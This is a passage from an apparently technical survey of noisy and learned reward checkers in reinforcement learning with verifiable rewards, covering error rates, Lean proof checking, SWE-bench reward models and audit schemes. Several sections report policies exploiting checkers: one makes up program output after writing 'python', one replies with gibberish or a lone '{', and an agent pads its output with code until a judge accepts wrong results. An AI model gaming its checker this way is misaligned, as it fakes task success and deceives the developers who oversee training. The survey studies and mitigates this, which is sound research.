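Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026). They trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, set each error rate between 0 and 50%, and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. More rollouts helped at every noise level, but policies trained with noisy checkers still did worse than those trained with accurate ones. Each doubling of the rollouts added 3.4 percentage points in the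 equation they fitted to the larger policy's results. They conclude that computation cannot replace a good checker.

The experiment is a weaker test of the theory than it appears, because it increased the number of rollouts per problem but kept training to one pass through the data. Larger groups reduce random error but don't speed up the average movement much, so the theory also predicts that the noisier runs will be behind after the same number of steps. However, Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that training rewards levelled off well before the end at every noise level, which suggests that more steps would have added little.

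The fitted equation can't show the gap closing either, because it adds the same amount per doubling whatever the error rates are. In some individual results, though, extra rollouts did make up for errors. With both error rates at 30% and 64 rollouts per problem, the larger policy did better than it did with a perfect checker and four rollouts. J was 0.4, so the required increase in rollouts under the rule of thumb is 6.25 times, and this run had 16 times as many. The same was true of the smaller policy with error rates of 40%, where the required increase is 25 times.

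This comparison is the relevant one for a developer choosing between checkers, because money saved on checks can pay for more rollouts. The gap that persists is between policies trained with the same number of rollouts.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also report that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found. Their equation predicts that accuracy peaks at 30% false positives and no false negatives, about seven points higher than with a perfect checker. But it also predicts that, with no false positives, accuracy rises as false negatives increase from 0 to 27%. The equation is therefore poor evidence that one kind of error is worse than the other. They ran each setting only once and advise caution about the predicted peak.

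Noise can lower the final accuracy if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which many developers add to keep training stable. El Mansouri and colleagues proved this for random errors. The errors weaken the reward's effect but not the penalty's, so training settles at a lower accuracy. By their formula, a policy that starts at 20% and has a very strong penalty, with a weight of 1, ends at 68% with a perfect checker and 54% with the one whose J is 0.75. With the weight of 0.01 that Mitsuhashi and colleagues used, the policy ends at almost 100% with either checker, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gap on GSM8K.

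El Mansouri and colleagues also found large losses in practice. A small policy reached 74.3% on GSM8K with perfect rewards, but only 62.2% with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives. Correcting the rewards for the known error rates raised this to 68.3%, recovering half of the loss. In the variant of GRPO they used, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction amounts to multiplying every advantage by 1/J. This adds no information about which answers are right, so at least half of the loss came from weaker updates.

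Other policies react very differently to similar noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards for some of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

### Errors that repeat

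Checkers with the same J can also have different effects on the same policy. Plesner and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter policy on short programming problems and reversed 10% of the test results in several ways. When they reversed all the results in a group together, the policy's best score was 0.891, close to the 0.900 it reached without noise. When they reversed the results of individual rollouts, its best score was 0.864, although J was 0.8 in both cases. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so on average the update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Reversing individual rollouts also distorts the comparisons within each group. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

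Extra rollouts help because random errors tend to cancel out, but errors in an answer key persist because a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a dataset whose labels were supposedly all wrong and found that some were right. After they removed the correct labels, policies trained on the remaining, incorrect labels did 8% to 10% worse on mathematics than policies trained on correct labels. Real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy in writing database queries by 5% to 12%.

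Weak test suites also make repeated errors, but they may do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed three families of policies as they trained on tests that accepted some wrong programs. J was well above zero, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that the share of wrong programs that passed should eventually fall to zero. The share did not grow in any family, which fits the theory, but it shrank in only one. In the other two it stayed flat, even when training continued for twice as long. If a policy learns to trigger a checker's errors, even a low error rate can ruin training, and J no longer predicts the outcome.

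### Is it worth paying for checks at all?

A developer could avoid rewards by training the policy to copy correct solutions. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, proved that, under certain conditions, this makes worse use of data. They compare two ways to improve the same starting model. One copies n correct solutions from an expert, and the other learns from verdicts on n of the model's own attempts.

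In their set-up, an attempt can be up to H tokens long and earns a point for every token from the moment it reaches the right answer, so scores range from 0 for an attempt that never succeeds to nearly H for one that succeeds almost at once. In the worst case, copying falls short of the best achievable score by at least about H/√n, while learning from verdicts falls short by at most about H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, and constant factors are ignored, the shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point. If H and n both double, the shortfalls are about 141 points and 1 point. When n grows in proportion to H, the gap therefore grows roughly as the square root of H, so verdicts become more valuable as policies reason for longer.

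The result holds only if the starting model's attempts at a problem vary in how quickly they succeed, and the model has a reasonable chance of producing some that are better than average. When solutions vary, a model trained to copy them has to imitate the slow ones along with the fast ones, whereas a model trained on verdicts can learn which kinds to prefer. If the attempts are all alike, copying works well. Setlur and colleagues found that common models meet both conditions. In their experiments on mathematics with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the advantage of using verdicts grew with the amount of training data and the length of the attempts.

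The proof compares equal numbers of solutions and verdicts, but a solution and a verdict may cost very different amounts. To come within 1% of the highest score, copying needs about 10,000 solutions and the other method needs about 100 verdicts, again ignoring constant factors. At those numbers, copying would be cheaper only if a checked rollout cost more than 100 times as much as an expert solution. This multiple is only illustrative, because the unknown constants could change it a lot. Copying often requires checks too, since a common way to collect correct solutions is to sample many attempts and keep those that pass.

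### Which rewards are practical?

A free noisy checker whose errors are random beats the reference check when J is above 1/√(1 + r). The table gives this threshold for four cost ratios, with rough examples of each.

| Cost ratio | J needed | Example of a check | Practical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | Answer key, software tests, Lean proof | Reference check on every rollout |
| 1 | 0.71 | One long judgment by a model as large as the policy | Usually the same, unless a much cheaper checker is nearly as accurate |
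| 10 | 0.30 | Several judgments of each written proof | Learned checker for most rollouts |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | Program that trains a model for an hour | Learned checker for nearly all rollouts |

The thresholds are for tasks of medium difficulty. When the policy rarely succeeds, a checker with many false positives needs a much higher J. The low threshold at the bottom of the table is also misleading in practice, because a checker with a J of 0.03 needs about a thousand times as many rollouts. The extra rollouts cancel any savings on the total cost and give the policy far more opportunities to find answers that the checker wrongly accepts.

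For protein designs, the wait for laboratory results limits training more than the cost of a single check does. For software tasks, the main constraint is often the cost of building the environment.

A learned checker also needs reference verdicts to train on. If it needs 5,000 verdicts and each takes an hour on one GPU, they cost $18,000 at the hypothetical rental price of $3.60 an hour. Checking every rollout directly would cost the same amount after about ten training steps.

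## What is lost when a learned checker replaces a costly one?

The break-even ratios are based on random errors, but a learned checker's errors follow patterns. Training a policy on the checker's verdicts can make the policy produce more of the answers that the checker misjudges. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) measured both the time such a checker saves and how its errors grow.

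### Waiting for Lean

The team at the Swiss university EPFL used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter policy to write Lean proofs. In each step, the policy attempted 128 theorems eight times, and 64 copies of Lean checked the 1,024 proofs, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof. A step took about 1,050 seconds on eight GPUs. The GPUs were idle for about 420 of those seconds, waiting for Lean.

At the invented prices used earlier, 420 seconds of checking costs 27 cents for 64 processor cores and $3.36 for the eight GPUs that sit idle. The idle GPUs therefore account for more than nine-tenths of the cost of checking. Adding processors didn't help much. In a separate test, going from 64 to 96 copies of Lean raised throughput by less than 1%, which Milikic and colleagues take as a sign that the slowest proofs limit throughput. They acknowledge that groups with far more processors, some with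 640 cores or more, may gain less from a learned checker.

The learned checker has two stages. First, an 8-billion-parameter classifier estimates the probability that Lean will accept the proof. If the estimate is below 50%, the checker rejects the proof. Otherwise, a 4-billion-parameter feedback model copies out the proof and inserts the output it predicts from Lean at each tactic, such as the remaining goals or an error message. It stops at the first error it predicts, and the checker accepts the proof only if the model reaches the end without predicting one.

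Copying a long proof one token at a time would be slow. Because most of the copy repeats the original, the system proposes the next eight tokens from the original and the model confirms them in parallel, which triples the feedback model's speed.

The models learned from 4.84 million Lean programs with known verdicts. Milikic and colleagues then tested them and ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier with 395 million parameters, on 68,932 proofs by three other policies.

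| Checker | Accuracy | AUC | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage checker | 87.8% | – | 3.5 |
| Feedback model alone | 85.1% | – | 3.3 |
| 8B classifier alone | 75.2% | 0.905 | 4.9 |
| ModernBERT | 58.6% | 0.862 | 264 |
| Lean, 64 copies | reference | – | 0.8 |

The learned checkers each ran on one GPU. ModernBERT is extremely fast, but rejecting every proof would have been slightly more accurate, at 59.2%. Its AUC shows that it ranks proofs fairly well. Its accuracy is low because its scores are too high, so a cut-off of 50% accepts many wrong proofs.

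### Keeping the verdicts that arrive in time

In training, Milikic and colleagues combined the learned checker with Lean. Both start on the proofs at the same time, and the learned checker runs on GPUs that would otherwise be idle. After 90 seconds on average, the learned checker has a prediction for every proof, and Lean has returned verdicts on about 43%. The system keeps Lean's verdicts, uses predictions for the rest and cancels the unfinished checks. A proof that contains a placeholder such as "sorry" earns no reward for correctness, whatever the prediction. The hybrid scheme cuts the time per training step by 31%, to 720 seconds.

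They trained for about 170 steps with each source of reward, then had Lean check the policies' proofs of the 488 problems in MiniF2F.

| Source of reward | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 |
| Hybrid | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 |
| Hybrid, second run | 62.7% | 72.1% | – |
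| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 |
| Two-stage checker without Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% | – |

On single attempts, the hybrid policy solved one fewer problem than the policy trained with Lean and the 60-second limit. The fairest comparison is with the 13-second limit, which shortens the step by the same amount. That policy solved 12 fewer problems than the hybrid one. Milikic and colleagues repeated only the hybrid training run, so the other results could vary more than the table suggests. Lean's verdicts cover fewer than half of the proofs in the hybrid run and add no waiting time, but training without them lowered the score by 3.2 percentage points.

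The 13-second limit probably did worse because it rejected too many correct proofs. Even the 60-second limit rejected some. In a sample of 24,576 rollouts, 870 ran out of time. When Lean had ten minutes per proof, it settled 797 of those 870 and accepted 463 (58% of the 797). The learned checker accepted 371 of those 463, so it can reward slow proofs that the time limit would reject. But these are few compared with its errors on the rollouts in the same sample that Lean had settled within the limit. There, the learned checker on its own accepted about 980 wrong proofs and rejected 15% of the correct ones.

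The learned checker also needs a lot of compute before it saves any. Training the two-stage checker and ModernBERT took 740 GPU-hours. A hybrid training run takes about 270 GPU-hours instead of 400, so it takes about six runs to save that much. The 740 GPU-hours don't include producing the verdicts for the 4.84 million training programs. That would take 64 copies of Lean between ten days and ten weeks, at the speeds Milikic and colleagues measured on two other collections of proofs.

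### The checker gets worse as the policy trains

To track the checkers' errors, Milikic and colleagues continued the hybrid runs to step 250 and later had Lean check all the proofs from three of the steps. They also did hybrid runs with each classifier in place of the two-stage checker, raising the larger classifier's cut-off to 86% to make it stricter. The first three columns of numbers give the false positive rate.

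| Learned checker in the hybrid run | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Solved in one attempt, about step 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage checker | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| 8B classifier | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

The checkers stayed the same throughout, so the rates rose because the policies' proofs changed. ModernBERT did the most harm, leaving the policy trained with it worse than before training. If it accepted nearly all the right proofs as well as the wrong ones, its accuracy implies that about half of the policy's proofs were right at step 25 and under 30% at step 125. This happened even though Lean checked roughly a third of the proofs.

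The two-stage checker held up much better, and most of its increase came before step 125. But the success rates come from about step 170, so they don't show whether its policy was still improving at step 250.

### Why the errors stop being random

Training makes every kind of accepted answer more common, including the wrong ones. Suppose 40% of a policy's proofs are right, and the checker accepts them all. Another 1% contain a particular false step that the checker always misses, and the other 59% have errors that it detects 95% of the time. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind by 1 plus its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

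| | Before training | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right proofs | 40% | 97.3% |
| Wrong proofs with the missed step | 1% | 2.4% |
| Other wrong proofs | 59% | 0.2% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 92% |

In this invented case, the false positive rate rises to 92% even though the policy improves greatly. Training removes the wrong proofs that the checker can detect, so nearly all the remaining ones are those it misses. A rising false positive rate therefore doesn't prove harm, and part of the two-stage checker's increase may have the same cause. Training does harm only if missed errors become more common relative to right answers. Here the ratio of missed errors to right answers stays at 1 to 40 because the checker always accepts both.

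Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, take this constant ratio as their baseline and look for reasons why real training departs from it. One reason is that a policy uses the same parameters for every task, so a trick it learns on one task spreads to others. Suppose the checker accepts a certain wrong answer, such as an empty one, on a share u of tasks, and the policy passes a share V of its attempts at every task. If advantages are simply rewards minus the group average, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where it doesn't. The average push is

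u × (1 − V) + (1 − u) × (−V) = u − V

Training therefore strengthens a trick that works on more tasks than the policy currently passes, and weakens one that works on fewer. V is low while the policy is still bad at its tasks, so training strengthens more tricks. As V rises, training starts to weaken some of them. The formula assumes that the policy gives the wrong answer equally often on every task and that each update carries over equally to all the other tasks. Real models don't meet either condition exactly.

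To test the idea, Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, which left the checker's basic error rate unchanged. When every problem had its own wrong answer, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 12.8% before training to 2.5% after, and accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, that share was 16.0% after training, and accuracy was 84.0%.

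The ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56%, so that average is not clearly above the starting level. But when the learning rate was tripled, the shared answer became much more common in all ten runs. The effect of sharing disappeared when each problem had its own parameters, which supports the explanation.

### What the policy has to do to be accepted

A trick can also ruin a policy by replacing the behaviour that leads to right answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave policies sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and altered an exact checker so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. In Gupta and Joshi's comparison, a policy's success rate reached 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

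In the "Certainly" case, the policy began its answers with that word and still did the sum, but it stopped improving because it now got the reward whether or not the result was right. In the "python" case, it wrote a short program and made up the output because it couldn't run the program. Each reward for this habit made careful arithmetic less likely.

The checker's initial false positive rate did not predict the problem, because a policy that rarely writes "python" at first rarely triggers the error. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers close to the right one. Training stalled when the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, but collapsed when it accepted them on only one side, even though the one-sided checker made fewer errors. Random errors only slowed training, as in the experiments on noise.

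Ordinary learned checkers have similar weaknesses that nobody put there on purpose. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a rule-based matcher judged mathematics answers first, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reconsidered the ones it rejected. Fine-tuning the model for this job raised the share of right answers it recovered from 49% to 62%, and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the fine-tuned model was worse than the original when used to reward another model during training. After about 450 training steps, the reward shot up because the model being trained had learned to reply with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Meanwhile, GPT-4o, the reference judge, found fewer and fewer right answers.

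At its best, that policy averaged 55.6% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original model and 55.0% with the matcher alone. The original model had the same weakness, accepting 24% of answers made up of meaningless symbols in a separate test, but the policy trained with it never exploited this. A training run without exploitation may therefore show only that the policy didn't find the flaw in time. Whether a run collapses also depends on chance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten runs with the same type of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

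*From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends checkers that give a verdict directly, because written reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate. One such checker resisted exploitation throughout training. But both classifiers in the EPFL experiment also gave direct verdicts, and they did worse than the checker that wrote out its feedback. The task may explain the difference, since the first checker only had to compare a short answer with an answer key, while the EPFL classifiers had to judge whole proofs without one.

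Learned checkers can be exploited outside mathematics too. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complicated code into its output on search tasks until the judge accepted wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

### The curves of 2022

Researchers measured this problem before the term RLVR existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models of human preferences. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

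The smaller model's score kept rising as optimisation continued. The true score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. If d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the gain in true score is roughly

best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

where α reflects the early benefit and β the damage that builds up later. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n selection, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the reward model chooses among about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers to choose from, the gain is only 0.66.

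Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also raised the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline in the true score to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A theoretical follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), examines how far a developer should optimise given the number of labelled comparisons.

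### Choosing one patch and scoring them all

Best-of-n selection is a convenient test of which checker will make a good reward, because it needs no training run, but it can be badly misleading. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned checkers, A and B, that read a coding agent's whole attempt at an issue and estimate the probability that its patch is correct. When the checkers were used to choose among attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues, A raised the success rate by 4.7 points and B by 4.5. When they were used as rewards, the policy trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

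Best-of-n selection depends only on which patch has the highest score, while training uses every score. Suppose two of eight patches are right. A checker gives them 0.9 and 0.3, and gives the six wrong ones 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Best-of-n selection picks a right patch. GRPO compares each score with the average, 0.475, so its update makes three wrong patches more likely and one right patch less likely. The checker's AUC is 0.75, because the right patch scores higher in nine of the 12 pairs of a right and a wrong patch.

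A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. A was also three times better calibrated, so its scores were closer to the actual success rates. About 70% of the patches that a well-calibrated checker scores at 0.7 are right. If half of all patches are right, a checker that scores every patch 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from it. Shum and colleagues' argument that a perfectly calibrated checker gives the same average update as the true verdicts therefore can't hold in general.

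A high AUC isn't enough either, as ModernBERT's inflated scores show. We can't tell from the SWE-RM comparison which of the two properties mattered more, because A and B differed in both and also in their training data. A's training set mixed several sources and had two successes for each failure, while B's came from one source and had four failures for each success.

### Four separate losses

Replacing the original check with a learned one gives up evidence from a real run, accuracy on new kinds of answers, resistance to exploitation, and knowledge of the error rate. The size of each loss varies greatly between tasks.

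A learned checker reads an answer without running it, so it loses the evidence that a real run would provide. The theorem by Lee and colleagues shows that this limits even a perfect reader when the answer is a program that trains a model. Lean proofs have no such limit, because the text of the proof and the library determine the verdict, but a learned checker can still miss an error that Lean would find at once. In one EPFL example, a proof cites a theorem under a name that Lean doesn't recognise. Lean reports an error there, but the feedback model continued to the end and accepted the proof.

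A learned checker loses more accuracy on error messages than on verdicts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the feedback model's predicted messages and goals scored 0.97 for correct proofs but only 0.62 for incorrect ones. Kim and Yun used the position of the first error to improve their rewards, and that signal would be much less reliable if the errors were predicted.

**A learned checker can lose accuracy on new kinds of answers.** Lean applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. The two-stage checker transferred well, scoring 86.5% to 89.3% accuracy on the three policies whose proofs it had not seen in training. The classifier alone scored 68.8% to 81.9%. Stronger policies can cause a much larger drop. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it checked got stronger.

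Learned checkers do better with more training data. When Shum and colleagues trained checkers on fewer than 5,000 attempts, giving them more patches to choose from sometimes lowered the success rate. A larger selection contains more unusual patches, and one undeserved high score is enough to make the checker choose wrongly. Some attempts are also too long for a checker to read. A version of their checker limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the attempts, while one with room for 256,000 tokens could score them all.

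A learned checker also doesn't update when the checker it was trained to imitate changes. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proofs with two versions of Lean and got different verdicts on 259. Someone who uses Lean directly only has to install the new version, while a learned checker needs new labels and more training to learn the changed verdicts.

**Resistance to exploitation.** A better checker is harder to exploit, but usually takes more computation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions. The judge applying the rubric was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, which takes more computation. A panel of three stronger models served as the reference. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit but which the whole panel rejected.

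With the cheap judge, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the expensive judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Before training, the cheap judge gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its medical judgments, about twice as often as the expensive one. Across the training runs in both subjects, it gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the expensive one. An error rate measured before training can therefore greatly understate the difference between two checkers.

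On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the cheap judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the expensive judge was still improving when training ended. Even the expensive judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that compared whole answers without a rubric preferred the answers from before training.

**The developer no longer knows the checker's error rate.** Milikic and colleagues had to run Lean on every proof from that step to find out that the two-stage checker's false positive rate had reached 28.9%, and this was the work the checker was supposed to save. Without Lean's results, a developer sees only the training reward, which rises whether the policy is learning the task or exploiting the checker. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the cheap judge, the training reward was highest at or near the end, although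 the panel's scores had peaked much earlier.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes policies trained on seven deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every rollout. The gap between the flawed and exact scores could be measured at each step only because the exact checker was a program that needed almost no resources to run. Such measurements are rare where checking is resource-intensive. In robotics, according to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), researchers have done little to establish how long a policy can train against a learned checker before the checker's score stops reflecting performance on the task.

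Mahmoud and colleagues found one warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It can be used to help decide when to stop training, but not to determine how many accepted answers are wrong.

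### What a learned checker adds

A learned checker can also judge answers that never get a result from the reference check, such as the slow Lean proofs. Dockerless likewise judges patches in repositories whose tests nobody can run.

Another benefit is a finer score, which can single out a nearly right patch even when every patch in the group fails its tests. Shum and colleagues therefore added the learned score to the test result:

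- tests passed: 1 + learned score
- tests failed: learned score
- attempt unfinished: learned score − 0.5

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so in the combined reward it can never raise a patch that fails the tests above one that passes. The learned checker, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 attempts labelled with real test results. The policy trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on tests alone. With the learned score alone, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off lower than with the combined reward.

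A three-point lead amounts to 15 issues, which a single pair of runs can't establish firmly. But the combined reward also led on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. A policy trained with a poorly calibrated checker did far worse on all four. On command-line tasks, for example, it scored 15.0%, compared with 30.0% for tests alone and 32.5% for the combined reward.

The combined reward doesn't reduce the amount of checking, because the tests still run on every patch. It can also be exploited. When every finished patch in a group fails, the learned score alone determines which ones the update strengthens. The training method divides by the group's standard deviation, so even scores between 0.02 and 0.05 produce full-sized advantages. The learned checker therefore has the most influence on the hardest issues, where the tests can't correct it.

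## How can a few expensive checks be put to best use?

When the reference checker is too expensive to run on every rollout, a developer can often still run it on some of them. How much those checks help depends on which answers or steps the developer checks and how the developer uses the verdicts.

### Screening out bad answers first

The simplest approach is to run a quick check on every answer and a more demanding one only on the answers that pass. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, does this. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts as starting points. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call the evaluation a cascade. Each new program starts with small tests and moves on to harder ones only if it does well enough at every earlier stage.

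The AlphaEvolve paper describes spending around 100 hours of computing on evaluating one program as feasible, because a search needs only thousands of model outputs. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions, so each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. In one search, AlphaEvolve used its evaluation cascade to test programs that look for faster ways to multiply matrices. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, known since 1969, needed 49.

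In an invented example, a quick check takes one hour of computing, the full evaluation takes 100, and one program in ten is good. The quick check passes 90% of the good programs and 20% of the bad ones, so 27% of programs go on to the full evaluation. The average computing time per program falls from 100 hours to 28, and 1,000 hours is enough to find an average of 3.2 good programs instead of one. The time saved shrinks as the share of good programs rises, because more programs pass the quick check. If 60% are good, the average rises to 63 hours.

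Screening answers with a quick check adds no false positives, because a wrong answer that passes it still has to pass the full check. Screening can err only by rejecting good answers. Those answers never reach the full check, so the developer can't recover them or tell how many there were. In AlphaEvolve, for instance, a program whose method works well only on large problems could fail the small tests.

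To limit this loss, Google's documentation for AlphaEvolve reserves outright rejection for basic faults. In Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the first stage looks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main code. A program that fails skips the expensive tests and gets a very large penalty. The second stage gives partial credit. According to Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs without a score and would lose a nearly correct program if it were left unscored.

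### Checking only the steps that matter

Screening reduces the number of checks on finished answers. But a coding agent can go wrong early and spend dozens of further steps on a bad idea, so it may be better to check some of its steps before it takes them. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to score each action the agent proposes, such as a command or a file edit. The agent goes ahead if the score is high enough. Otherwise it proposes two alternatives, the small model scores all three, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

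The alternatives cost money because the agent has to write them, and so does the scoring if a large model does it. Zou and colleagues estimate the cost of an attempt as

(1 − z) × [x × (1 + αc(n − 1)) + y × (1 + c(n − 1)) + c × (x + βy)] + cost of deciding which steps to check

where x and y are what the agent normally spends on reading and writing, c is the share of steps checked, and n is the number of actions compared at each of those steps. Text that the server has already processed costs a fraction α of the normal reading price, and β is the checker's writing cost relative to the agent's. Better decisions may also shorten the attempt, by a share z. The first two terms in the square brackets are the agent's reading and writing, and the third is the checker's.

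Zou and colleagues calculate how much shorter an attempt must become to offset the cost of the checks. They assume that reading normally costs four times as much as writing, that α is 0.2 and that β is 2. The table also gives the cost of an attempt that doesn't get shorter, with three actions per checked step. It excludes the cost of choosing the steps.

| Steps checked | Cost with a free checker | Saving in steps needed | Cost if the agent's own model checks | Saving in steps needed |
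|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04× | 3% | 1.10× | 9% |
| 15% | 1.11× | 10% | 1.29× | 22% |
| 100% | 1.72× | 42% | 2.92× | 66% |

The largest observed saving in steps was 19%, so checking every step can't pay for itself at these prices. Actual costs were higher than the formula suggests. When one agent's own model checked every step, its attempts became 17% shorter. The formula then gives 2.4 times the normal cost, but the measured cost was 3.35 times. One likely reason is that the formula charges the normal attempt full price for reading, although in practice that attempt gets the discount too.

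They tested several strategies with two agents, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Strategy | MiniMax: solved | Cost | DeepSeek: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Agent's own model picks one of three full attempts | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| Agent's own model checks every step | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
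| Small model checks every step | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
| SWE-Verifier checks 3% to 4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

SWE-Verifier solved about eight more issues per agent than using no checks, and cost roughly 10% more. Repeated runs with the same settings differed by about one percentage point, so the gain is small but probably real. The saving over the other strategies is much clearer. However, the costs leave out the small model, which has to read and score every step to decide which ones need alternatives.

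Which steps get checked matters more than how many. In an earlier trial, the agent solved 76.6% of issues when only the closing steps of each attempt were checked (4% of the total), and 75.0% when every fifth step was checked. More checking can even lower the success rate. On a harder subset of 202 issues, one version of the small model raised the rate from 68.5% to 72.3% by checking 0.5% of steps, but the rate fell to 67.2% when it checked every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learned from very different actions by weak and strong agents, whereas one agent's alternatives often differ only slightly.

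The weak point is choosing which steps to check. If the small model gives a bad action a high score, that action isn't checked again. Zou and colleagues also used the checks to guide agents that were already trained, so the results don't show how much the checks would help as rewards during training.

In training, a learner can gain much more from a check on an intermediate fact than from a check on the outcome. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) tested this on artificial tasks in which the right decision depends on a combination of hidden facts, each of which usually matches one early report. With four hidden facts and 32 reports, no single report predicts the outcome, so a learner that checked only outcomes had to find the right set of four among 35,960 and needed about 21,000 attempts. A learner that checked the hidden facts could match each to its report separately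 and needed about 600. With each fact check priced at a tenth of an outcome check, the second learner spent 87 times less. Most real tasks are less extreme, since partly correct reasoning usually improves the odds of success.

### Auditing at random

Screening and step checks both use a cheap checker to decide what the expensive one examines, so neither will find the kinds of errors that the cheap checker always misses. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record can't reveal these errors either. If some accepted answers are wrong, the cheap checker's verdicts, and therefore the whole training run, are exactly the same as if all of those answers were right, so detecting the errors requires verdicts from outside the run.

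A random audit supplies them. The learned checker scores every answer, and the reference checker also judges each one with probability p (in this section p is a probability, not the cost of a rollout). If g is the learned score and y the true verdict, the corrected reward is

- without an audit: g
- with an audit: g + (y − g) ÷ p

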